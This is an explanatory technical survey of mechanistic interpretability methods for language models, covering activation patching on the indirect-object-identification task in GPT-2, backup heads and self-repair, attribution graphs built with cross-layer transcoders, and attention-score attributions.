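Butler and colleagues tested inputs of 256 to 512 words, 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 parts, counting both image and caption. For an input with n parts, they used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) masks, which is 5,000 to 20,000 for a 300-word review. ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25% more accurate than a linear model without interactions, and the gap grew with more masks. The trees it uses to imitate the model did badly in simulations where large interactions did not contain smaller ones. If the trees imitate the model poorly, the interactions they find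 may not be the model's own, so a user should check R² for each input before trusting them.

In 2026, Lou, Yan and colleagues still listed SPEX and ProxySPEX among the ways to make long prompts feasible to analyze, though they tried every mask on their own ten words. Both methods use a different transform and much longer inputs than an earlier study by a separate group of researchers, but the sparsity they exploit supports that study's finding. Butler and colleagues regard finding which input combinations matter as a first step before asking how the model computes with them. They have also run ProxySPEX on attention heads instead of words.

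## Intervening on components that interact

Masking words shows which combinations of inputs an output depends on, but not which parts of the network combine them. To find those parts, researchers overwrite activations inside the network without changing the input. Much of what they know about this method comes from one small task. A language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls this task indirect object identification, or IOI, and works out how GPT-2 small performs it.

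The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name, and it was higher in 99.3% of them. Wang and colleagues attribute most of this performance to 26 heads that together find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

Duplicate-token heads signal that "John" has occurred before, and previous-token and induction heads deliver the same signal by another route. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") pass the signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces attention to "John". Three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from 0), then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers lower the right name's score. Eight backup name movers take over if someone removes the regular ones, which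 is why this circuit is so hard to test.

### Patching in two directions

Activation patching takes two prompts and three runs, as *PatchLens* (2026) describes it:

1. Run the model on the original input and save its activations.
2. Run it on the contrast input and save those too.
3. Run one of the inputs again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value from the other input. Let everything after it recompute, and see how the output changes.

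For IOI, a common contrast input is the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Write a for the original input, a′ for the contrast input and M for the component. Y(a, M(a′)) is the output, here the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", when the model runs on a but M has the value it takes on a′. The two directions of patching then measure

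natural indirect effect: NIE(M) = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

pure indirect effect: PIE(M) = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The NIE is what the output loses when M alone takes its contrast value. The PIE is what returns when the model runs on the contrast input and M alone regains its original value. Interpretability researchers also call the two directions noising and denoising. (The names vary. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, used that name for what is here the PIE.)

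Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. Noising tests whether a component is necessary to keep the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The small networks with two neurons, h1 and h2, show the difference. The original input is x = 1, which switches both neurons on, and the contrast input is x = 0.

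| How the output combines h1 and h2 | NIE of h1 | PIE of h1 | Loss when both take contrast values |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR: h1 + h2, capped at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive: half of h1 + half of h2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A researcher who uses only noising will find both neurons of the AND and neither neuron of the OR. With denoising it is the other way round.

The difference between the two effects is an interaction:

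NIE(M) − PIE(M) = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

This is the same formula as for two features, with the component as one feature and the rest of the model as the other. It gives 1 for the AND, −1 for the OR and 0 for the additive network.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the interaction vanishes if everything after the component is linear, and that it tends to be small if the two inputs produce similar activations. The paper also measures both effects for every head in several models. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the contrast changes one word from singular to plural, the two rankings of heads were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.996). For IOI with three new names the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was as low as 0.15. When the correlation is that low, a list of important heads depends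 mostly on which direction the researcher chose.

Denoising also tends to make late components look self-sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, even though the head is part of the mechanism, because the neuron's saved activation already includes the head's effect.

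### What to put in place of an activation

Setting an activation to zero is the simplest way to remove it. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the activation's usual level as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing heads gave noisy results.

An average keeps the usual level, but it also keeps any task information that all the averaged inputs share, as with the neuron for "a verb comes next". Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the signal "a name has occurred twice", which several heads in the circuit contribute. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three different names. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, because otherwise the same position could hold a verb in one sentence and a name in another.

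A value from a contrast input has two advantages: a real input produces it, and it changes only what differs between the inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it over zeros and averages for most purposes. The choice of contrast again determines which components show up. If the contrast swaps Mary and John, noising ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26. With three new names instead, one of those heads, 5.5, ranks second. The induction heads presumably drop out because a name still repeats after the swap, so their signal hardly changes.

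### Estimating effects from gradients

Exact patching takes one run per component for every prompt. That is manageable for the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, but the model also has 32,491 connections between components, and larger models have far more. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate, which multiplies the difference between the two activations by the slope of the output. Arora and colleagues used the same kind of estimate for neurons, but here the slope is taken on the original input. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for connections. According to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), it scores every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass.

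The estimate treats the output as linear between the two activations. Suppose y is 2h, capped at 1, and h falls from 1 to 0. The output also falls from 1 to 0, but the cap applies whenever h is above 0.5, so the slope at h = 1 is 0 and so is the estimate. Hanna and colleagues propose EAP-IG, which averages the slopes over several blends of the contrast and original inputs, five in their case. If h simply copies the input, the slope is 2 at 0.2 and 0.4, and 0 at 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The average slope gives an estimate of 0.8, much closer to the true effect of 1.

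Blending has its own drawback, because it moves all the components together. With many steps, the method gives h1 a score of 0.5 in each of the three networks in the table, so the score doesn't distinguish AND, OR and additive combinations. Plain attribution patching reproduces the correct NIEs of 1, 0 and 0.5, so it also misses the OR.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, though exact patching sometimes did better than both. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe two further ways attribution patching misses important components and suggest corrections. But all these methods approximate the effect of changing one component, and that effect can be misleading even when researchers measure it exactly.

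### A backup that hides the primary

Consider a network with a primary component p and a backup b that switches on only when p is silent:

p = x

b = ReLU(x − p)

y = p + b

On the original input, x = 1, the primary is on and the backup is off. On the contrast input, x = 0, both are off.

| Intervention with x = 1 | p | b | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Set p to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
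| Set b to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set p to 0 and pin b at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The primary component produces the whole output, but patching it has no effect because the backup recomputes and produces the missing output. Pinning the backup at its value from the unpatched run prevents this, and the effect of the primary becomes 1. Woodward's definition of a direct cause also requires pinning the backup, since it is based on what changes when all other variables stay fixed.

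Denoising would find the primary here, because setting p to 1 when x = 0 gives y = 1. But neither direction finds the backup, because it is 0 on both inputs and patching it changes nothing. It looks just like a neuron that never switches on. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, slopes and single-ablation effects in the intact model. When they do, no score that uses only this information can distinguish them.

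Philosophers call this pattern preemption, a standard problem in the theory of actual causation, which studies what caused a particular event. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's stone would have broken the bottle anyway, so the outcome doesn't depend on her throw, even though she obviously broke the bottle. One solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone never actually hit the bottle. Given that fact, the bottle would have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown.

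Pinning doesn't help if both stones hit at the same moment, because then Billy's stone did hit. Similarly, in the OR network, silencing h1 has no effect when h2 is pinned at its clean value of 1, so a researcher has to silence both neurons to see that either matters. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that tests that change one thing at a time predictably miss causes that are each sufficient on their own.

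Mueller also points out that dependence in networks is generally not transitive. In the backup network, silencing p changes b, and switching b on by hand changes y from 1 to 2. Yet silencing p leaves y unchanged, because the loss of p and the gain from b cancel out. Anyone who tests the two links separately and joins them into a chain will wrongly predict that silencing p changes y.

### Backups in GPT-2

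Real models also compensate for removed components, which researchers call self-repair or the Hydra effect. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference on their IOI prompts fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell by another 0.57. This is strong evidence that the backups do part of the repair, since freezing them blocks only their response to the removal. The further fall is about half of the rise in the backups' direct contribution, so other components may compensate for the freezing.

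To find such backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. For b in the small network, the effect grows from 0 to 1. In GPT-2, the method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The 94% drops to about 40% when they instead remove three other heads whose loss does similar damage, so the method detects backups for these particular name movers and not just heads that matter in any damaged model.

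However, someone has to specify which heads are the primaries, and the method is less convincing outside this circuit. Its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average agreement was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match.

Measurements by Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues only partly fit the division of heads into primaries and backups. Name mover 9.9 has the highest PIE of all heads, 2.575, but its NIE is only 0.294, as one would expect if other heads can replace it. But three of the four backups that behave most like name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Head 10.2 was a more typical backup, and its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers stopped working. Head 11.2 lowered the logit difference by 0.36 while the name movers worked and raised it by 0.24 when they didn't. Part of the disagreement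 with Gong and colleagues could come from the replacement values, since they set heads to zero and this study used contrast inputs.

The same study found an interaction between the whole circuit and the rest of the model. Replacing the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact but subtract 1.08 when it has been replaced. It therefore makes little sense to assign these heads a single contribution without specifying what else is running.

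### Sorting connections into AND, OR and additive

If noising finds ANDs and denoising finds ORs, running both should distinguish the two. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this for the connections in GPT-2 small. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

They checked the labels by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did clearly more. Removing one OR connection did little damage. The labels also fit the known roles of the heads in the IOI circuit. OR connections nearly always came from heads with the same function, which can substitute for one another, while AND connections tended to come from heads with different functions.

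The labels depend on the cutoff for including a connection. Chen and colleagues make both searches return the same number of connections, and a connection that narrowly misses one list gets the wrong label. Removing the circuits found using both directions did more damage to the task, but these circuits were no more faithful than those found by noising alone. Chen and colleagues accept that this makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

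### Learning which sets of heads to test

Testing every set of heads would catch all these cases, but 144 heads form about 10⁴³ sets. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, introduce a method called JuntaLearner that learns which sets are worth testing. (In mathematics, a junta is a function that depends on only a few of its inputs.)

Their starting point is a version of the NIE for a set of components M, with a second set W pinned at its clean values:

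NIE(M; W) = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

The components in W are called witnesses, a term from the theory of actual causation, and each comes later in the network than at least one component in M. In the bottle example, the witness is the fact that Billy's stone never hits. Since nobody knows in advance which components are backups, the researchers average over many random choices of witnesses. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the backups have an effect of 0.74 and the primary name movers 0.14 when patching without witnesses. With witnesses, the backups have an effect of 0.60 and the name movers 1.16.

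JuntaLearner gives every head a trainable score and repeats three steps:

1. Add random noise to the scores and pick the k heads with the highest totals.
2. Patch these heads to their contrast values, pin the witnesses (if any), let the rest of the model recompute and measure how much of the logit difference disappears.
3. Adjust the scores so that sets with larger effects become more likely. Picking the top k is a yes-or-no choice with no slope, so this step uses the slope of a smoothed version.

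The sets shrink during training, from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 in GPT-2. Large sets can include both a primary head and its backup, while smaller sets help separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be in a good set. This produces a ranking of all heads, and the top n form the circuit of size n.

### Faithfulness, necessity and specificity

To judge a circuit, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues measure the average logit difference when contrast values replace no heads, all heads, the heads in the circuit, or the rest (all heads outside it). Then

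faithfulness = (Y(rest replaced) − Y(all replaced)) / (Y(none replaced) − Y(all replaced))

necessity = (Y(none replaced) − Y(circuit replaced)) / (Y(none replaced) − Y(all replaced))

specificity = (necessity for this task) − (average necessity for other tasks)

The last formula caps necessity for the task at 1 and sets any negative value for another task to 0. The paper calls necessity "kill" and specificity "net".

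A circuit can be perfectly faithful without being necessary. In the network with p and b, the circuit {p} has a faithfulness of 1, because y is still 1 when b takes its contrast value. Its necessity is 0, because b keeps y at 1 when p is removed. The circuit {b} gets the same two scores, and only {p, b} gets 1 on both.

Specificity catches a different problem, where a component is necessary for a task but not particular to it. Patching the MLP in GPT-2's first layer destroys performance on every task the researchers tried, so that MLP scores very well on necessity for IOI but explains nothing about IOI in particular.

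The researchers tested GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on indirect object identification (IOI), subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeating a sequence of words, and tracking which object is in which box. They averaged each measure over circuits of different sizes, giving small ones more weight. They mainly compared their method with exact patching of single heads, the gradient methods, and Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), which learns a ranking by patching everything outside the circuit. "Signed" means that heads with a negative effect go to the bottom of the ranking, instead of being ranked by the size of their effect alone.

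| Method | Faithfulness | Necessity | Specificity | Lowest specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact patching, signed | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP, signed | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |
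| Exact patching, unsigned | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The first four columns of results favour JuntaLearner, but with one setting per model it beats signed exact patching by at most 0.01 on average. Taking the sign into account improves exact patching by far more, 0.07 to 0.09. JuntaLearner's small gain is a bit disappointing for a method designed to capture what single-head tests miss.

The tuned version has a clearer lead, especially on specificity. But the researchers tried between 24 and 76 settings for each combination of model and task, then picked the best one separately for each measure, using the score the table reports. Some of the lead probably comes from this selection. The final ranking also depends on engineering choices that the researchers say do not follow from the causal theory, such as rescaling the gradients at every step and limiting how much one step can count.

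In Qwen3, the signed version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on necessity for four of the five tasks, but its specificity was negative for three. It kept picking the same heads for different tasks, so its circuits were necessary mainly because they contained heads that the model uses for almost everything. MAttr, which trains directly for something close to faithfulness, had the best worst-case faithfulness (0.42) but did worse than JuntaLearner's single setting on necessity in 12 of the 15 cases. On the public benchmark MIB, one untuned run of JuntaLearner also beat MAttr on necessity and specificity, while MAttr recovered the behaviour with smaller circuits.

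JuntaLearner has a clearer advantage in speed on large models, because the compute it needs doesn't grow with the number of heads. On Llama, training took about 15 minutes for the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact patching.

The evidence favours training on sets over pinning witnesses. In a statistical model that the researchers fitted to their runs, training on shrinking sets improved all three measures on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen3, compared with training on single heads. Pinning all the available witnesses made all three measures worse on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 it improved specificity but lowered the other two. The three settings behind the second row of the table pin no witnesses.

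The witnesses can still be right about the name movers. The necessity test leaves every other head free to respond, so a circuit scores well only if it includes the backups that would otherwise take over. Pinning the backups during training removes the reason to include them. To find out which heads produced "Mary" on a normal run, one should pin the backups and credit the name movers. Stopping the model from producing "Mary" requires silencing both the name movers and the backups.

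## Tracing how one feature drives another inside a language model

Patching can show that the name movers in GPT-2 depend on the S-inhibition heads. But a head can carry several signals at once, and patching it replaces all of them. To find what one component passes to another, researchers trace effects between features. They draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, and each edge gives the direct effect of one feature on another.

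*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build an attribution graph. Anyone can now build one for popular open-weights models with the library from Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

### Replacing the MLP layers

MLP layers make it hard to trace effects between features. A feature's effect on an MLP's output depends on everything else that enters the layer, because the neurons are nonlinear. A transcoder avoids this problem by mapping the layer's input directly to a list of features, most of them inactive, and those features to the layer's output.

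Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Its features take their input from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

f_L = JumpReLU(E_L · x_L)

estimated MLP output at layer L = D_1→L · f_1 + D_2→L · f_2 + … + D_L→L · f_L

Here x_L is the residual stream at layer L, f_L is the list of feature activations there, and E and D are learned matrices. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training minimises the squared error of the estimates plus a penalty that keeps most features off. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small production model at the time, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

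Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's estimate gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To leave out easy cases, the researchers chose prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% probability. This is a good result for a model with every MLP layer replaced, but the replacement model often can't be used to explain the original's output because it gives a different one.

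Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the estimate, as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the layer normalisation divisors at the values they took when the original model ran on the prompt. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's output exactly. As with the graphs of AND patterns, this match holds by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

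### Computing the edges

Once attention and normalisation are frozen, the route from one feature to the next consists only of additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge(s → t) = activation of s × weight(s → t)

The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is the sum of the contributions from every path through the residual stream and attention heads that does not pass through another feature. One backward pass per target gives the weights of all its incoming edges, which add up to the target's input before the threshold is applied.

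The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the output logits and the transcoder's errors. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph does not explain what produced the error.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 3 and receives these inputs:

| Source | Activation × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 × 0.5 | 2 |
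| "say a capital" feature | 2 × 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Error node | | 0.5 |

The total is 4, so the feature is active with a value of 4. Without "Texas" the total is 2, and without "say a capital" it is 2.5. Both are below the threshold, so removing either source switches the feature off. The edges add, but the threshold makes the feature act as an AND of the two sources. Although the edge from "Texas" is only 2, removing "Texas" lowers the target's activation from 4 to 0. Determining whether two features interact therefore requires the target's threshold as well as its edges.

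### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate each node's influence on the output. They take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. A path's strength is the product of its rescaled edges, and a node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output. In the example, "Texas" supplies 2/4 = 50% of the input to "say Austin". If a "Dallas" feature supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", its influence on "say Austin" along this path is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

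If A is the matrix of rescaled edges and I the identity matrix, the influences along paths of every length are

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. A drawback of taking absolute values is that two strong edges that cancel each other both look important.

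A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, on a prompt about an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough, so they group features by hand.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

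In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both promote "say Austin" features, which promote the output. The researchers conclude that the model reasons in two steps but also uses a shortcut that skips the middle step.

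They then suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group reduced the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. They had labelled and grouped the features before running these tests, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

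The best evidence comes from swapping one group of features for another. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt activates a group of "California" features. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features on the original prompt and activated the "California" group instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Simply disrupting the model would be very unlikely to produce the capital of the state they had chosen. They made similar swaps with places that are not US states, though in some cases they had to activate the new features more strongly.

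The swap shows that the model can use a state feature to choose a capital, but not how much the "Texas" feature and the shortcut each contribute to its ordinary answer, "Austin".

### What an edge proves

An edge proves that one feature affects another in the replacement model, but the effect is only a hypothesis about the original model until an intervention confirms it.

The two models can work differently even when the transcoder is accurate. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. On a similar prompt about capitals, it reduced the average path length from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the graph with separate transcoders also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark"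 features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If the original model works that way too, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares a graph with a mechanism that researchers had already studied. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder found features for large numbers, but one of the most influential promoted roughly the same years whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another was active only for starting years from 06 to 14. The researchers picked these features by hand from a graph of one prompt and measured each one's effect in isolation,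 so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a transcoder can divide a computation differently from the network's neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues test edges in the original model using constrained patching. They multiply a feature's activation by a chosen factor, calculate how this changes the MLP outputs over a range of layers, and hold the outputs at those changed values, so only later layers can respond. They also freeze attention patterns.

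Suppose feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the output. Suppressing A in this way will almost always reduce B, because the test repeats the arithmetic that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues accept that these direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The effects on C and the output are informative because they have to pass through the original MLP layers. In the Dallas experiments, the drop in "Texas" may therefore be weak evidence, depending on the layers involved, while the output's change to other capitals is much stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues also regard the effects on the output as the most important test.

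The researchers also made choices that favour a positive result. They usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so the researchers set them to negative multiples of their original values, although transcoder features are never negative on their own. They attribute the small effect of zeroing to each feature capturing only part of the mechanism. This is plausible, but it means the experiments don't measure how much of the behaviour the features account for.

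An addition example shows how coarse the predictions are. Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95, and the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the same logic would give 92, but the model answered 91. The graph predicted which part of the answer would change, but not its new value.

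They also tested edges more systematically by removing each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect in the original model. In a separate test, they perturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way. One layer later, the activations in the two models had changed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over later layers, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

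### Why a head attends where it does

Freezing attention leaves a gap in the explanation. One prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Sally, and its next sentence stops right after a second "Aunt", which Haiku follows with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features for "Sally" at the earlier position promote "Sally" at the end. This shows only that some heads copied the name, not why they attended to "Sally" rather than to another word.

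Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, called the formation of attention patterns the core remaining problem. They had trained multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions using weighted mixtures of several heads' attention patterns. These features were often easy to interpret, but the method takes the patterns from the original model, so it can't explain them.

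Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the patterns with QK attributions. The name refers to the query (the current position) and the key (a position the head may attend to). Before a head turns its scores into attention weights, the score for each pair of positions is

score = sum over query features i and key features j of (activation of i) × (activation of j) × weight(i, j)

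Friedman and colleagues used this kind of decomposition to write rules that hold across many inputs, but here it explains a score on one prompt. Suppose the query position has two active features with activations 2 and 1, and the key position has two with activations 3 and 1. The weight is 0.5 between the first query feature and the first key feature, 1 between the second query feature and the second key feature, and 0 for the other combinations.

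| Query feature | Key feature | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2) | First (3) | 0.5 | 3 |
| First (2) | Second (1) | 0 | 0 |
| Second (1) | First (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Second (1) | Second (1) | 1 | 1 |

The score is 3 + 1 = 4, and removing the first key feature leaves 1. Each contribution is a pure interaction because it is a product, which is zero if either feature is missing. In a real head, the sum also includes terms for constant offsets and for the part of the activations that the features don't capture.

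The attention weight also depends on the scores of other positions. If there is only one other position and its score is 2, the head puts e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²) ≈ 88% of its attention on our position. Removing the first key feature reduces this to about 27%. If the other position's score is 0, the same removal reduces the attention only from 98% to 73%. QK attributions can explain the other position's score too, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which other positions matter.

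### Which heads carry an edge

To choose which scores to explain, researchers need to know which heads carry an edge. This is difficult in a graph made with transcoders because its features can be many layers apart. If each layer had 16 heads, a signal could pass through any one of them or bypass them all at each layer, so a signal crossing five layers would have 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, possible routes.

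Kamath and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge may still pass through several heads side by side, but no longer through a chain of heads in different layers. The contribution of head h, called its head loading, is

loading of h = a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h(p_s, p_t)

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, v_s and v_t their directions, and p_s and p_t their positions. The matrices V_h and O_h transform what the head moves, and the last factor is the attention weight between the two positions. Summing the loadings of all heads in a layer gives the part of the edge that attention carries.

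Because the method does not use transcoders, edges through an MLP layer are no longer linear. They are gradient-based estimates that may be accurate only very close to the prompt under study.

### Aunt Sally, antonyms and multiple choice

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges to the final "Sally". Their scores came partly from a general tendency to attend to names and partly from a match between features for the name of an aunt or uncle, active at both positions. Earlier in the network, other heads made this match possible by copying to "Sally" the information that the previous word was "Aunt". They did so because features for a first name at "Sally" matched features for a title at "Aunt".

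Kamath and colleagues tested this account by scaling down the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only when calculating attention scores, so the information that the heads would copy stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the feature helps determine where these heads attend.

They had to steer between 3 and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect they needed so many because of self-repair, in which later heads start attending to "Sally" when the first ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, steering fewer than half as many heads was enough. The remaining heads may be needed because one behaviour is spread over several heads. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature of a multi-token transcoder to a single head in the 18-layer model, they usually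 needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy.

Haiku also completes the French version of "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features but did not explain the reversal. Head loadings traced these edges to a limited number of heads, whose scores depended on features for "opposite" on the query side and features for adjectives on the key side. Suppressing the "opposite" features in the scores made the model predict "petit" or synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but weaker effect. So the "opposite" features help the model choose the opposite adjective, rather than only making some adjective likely.

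The model had to choose whether the Second World War ended in 1776 (A), 1945 (B) or 1865 (C). The old graph could only show that the model answered "B" because it had attended to "B". According to the QK attributions, the heads responsible attend to a "correct answer" feature, more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the feature at the tokens of answer B and adding it at those of A or C, which shifted the model's answer. However, they couldn't explain in detail how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because error nodes hid the inputs coming from the question.

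Kamath and colleagues used QK attributions to study how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" because the two fitted together, and others attended from "red" to "banana" because they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". There was no clear evidence for the more obvious method, in which the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with "yellow". The same heads also appeared to check whether 18 + 5 is 23, but the evidence for this comes from attention patterns and attributions, with no reported intervention.

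### Contrastive covariance

QK attributions can only be as good as the features that the autoencoder learned. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid autoencoders by comparing examples. For a property such as "is a fruit", they collect queries q, keys k⁺ that match the query in this property, and keys k⁻ that don't match but are otherwise similar. They then compute

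difference = average of (q · k⁺ᵀ) − average of (q · k⁻ᵀ)

Each product is a table containing every coordinate of the query multiplied by every coordinate of the key. For example, let z be 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and let the query be (2z, 1), the matching key (z, 3) and the other key (−z, 3). The product of the first coordinates averages 2 for matching keys and −2 for the others, so the difference is 4. The product of the second coordinates is always 3, so it cancels, and the mixed products average 0 when both values of z are equally common. The difference between the two average tables therefore contains only the product of the coordinates that represent the category. In a real head, the property may lie along any direction, or several, and a standard matrix decomposition finds them.

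Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single attention heads trained on artificial data with known properties. It recovered the right number of dimensions when the head had room for all of them, but not when the head had to compress them into fewer dimensions.

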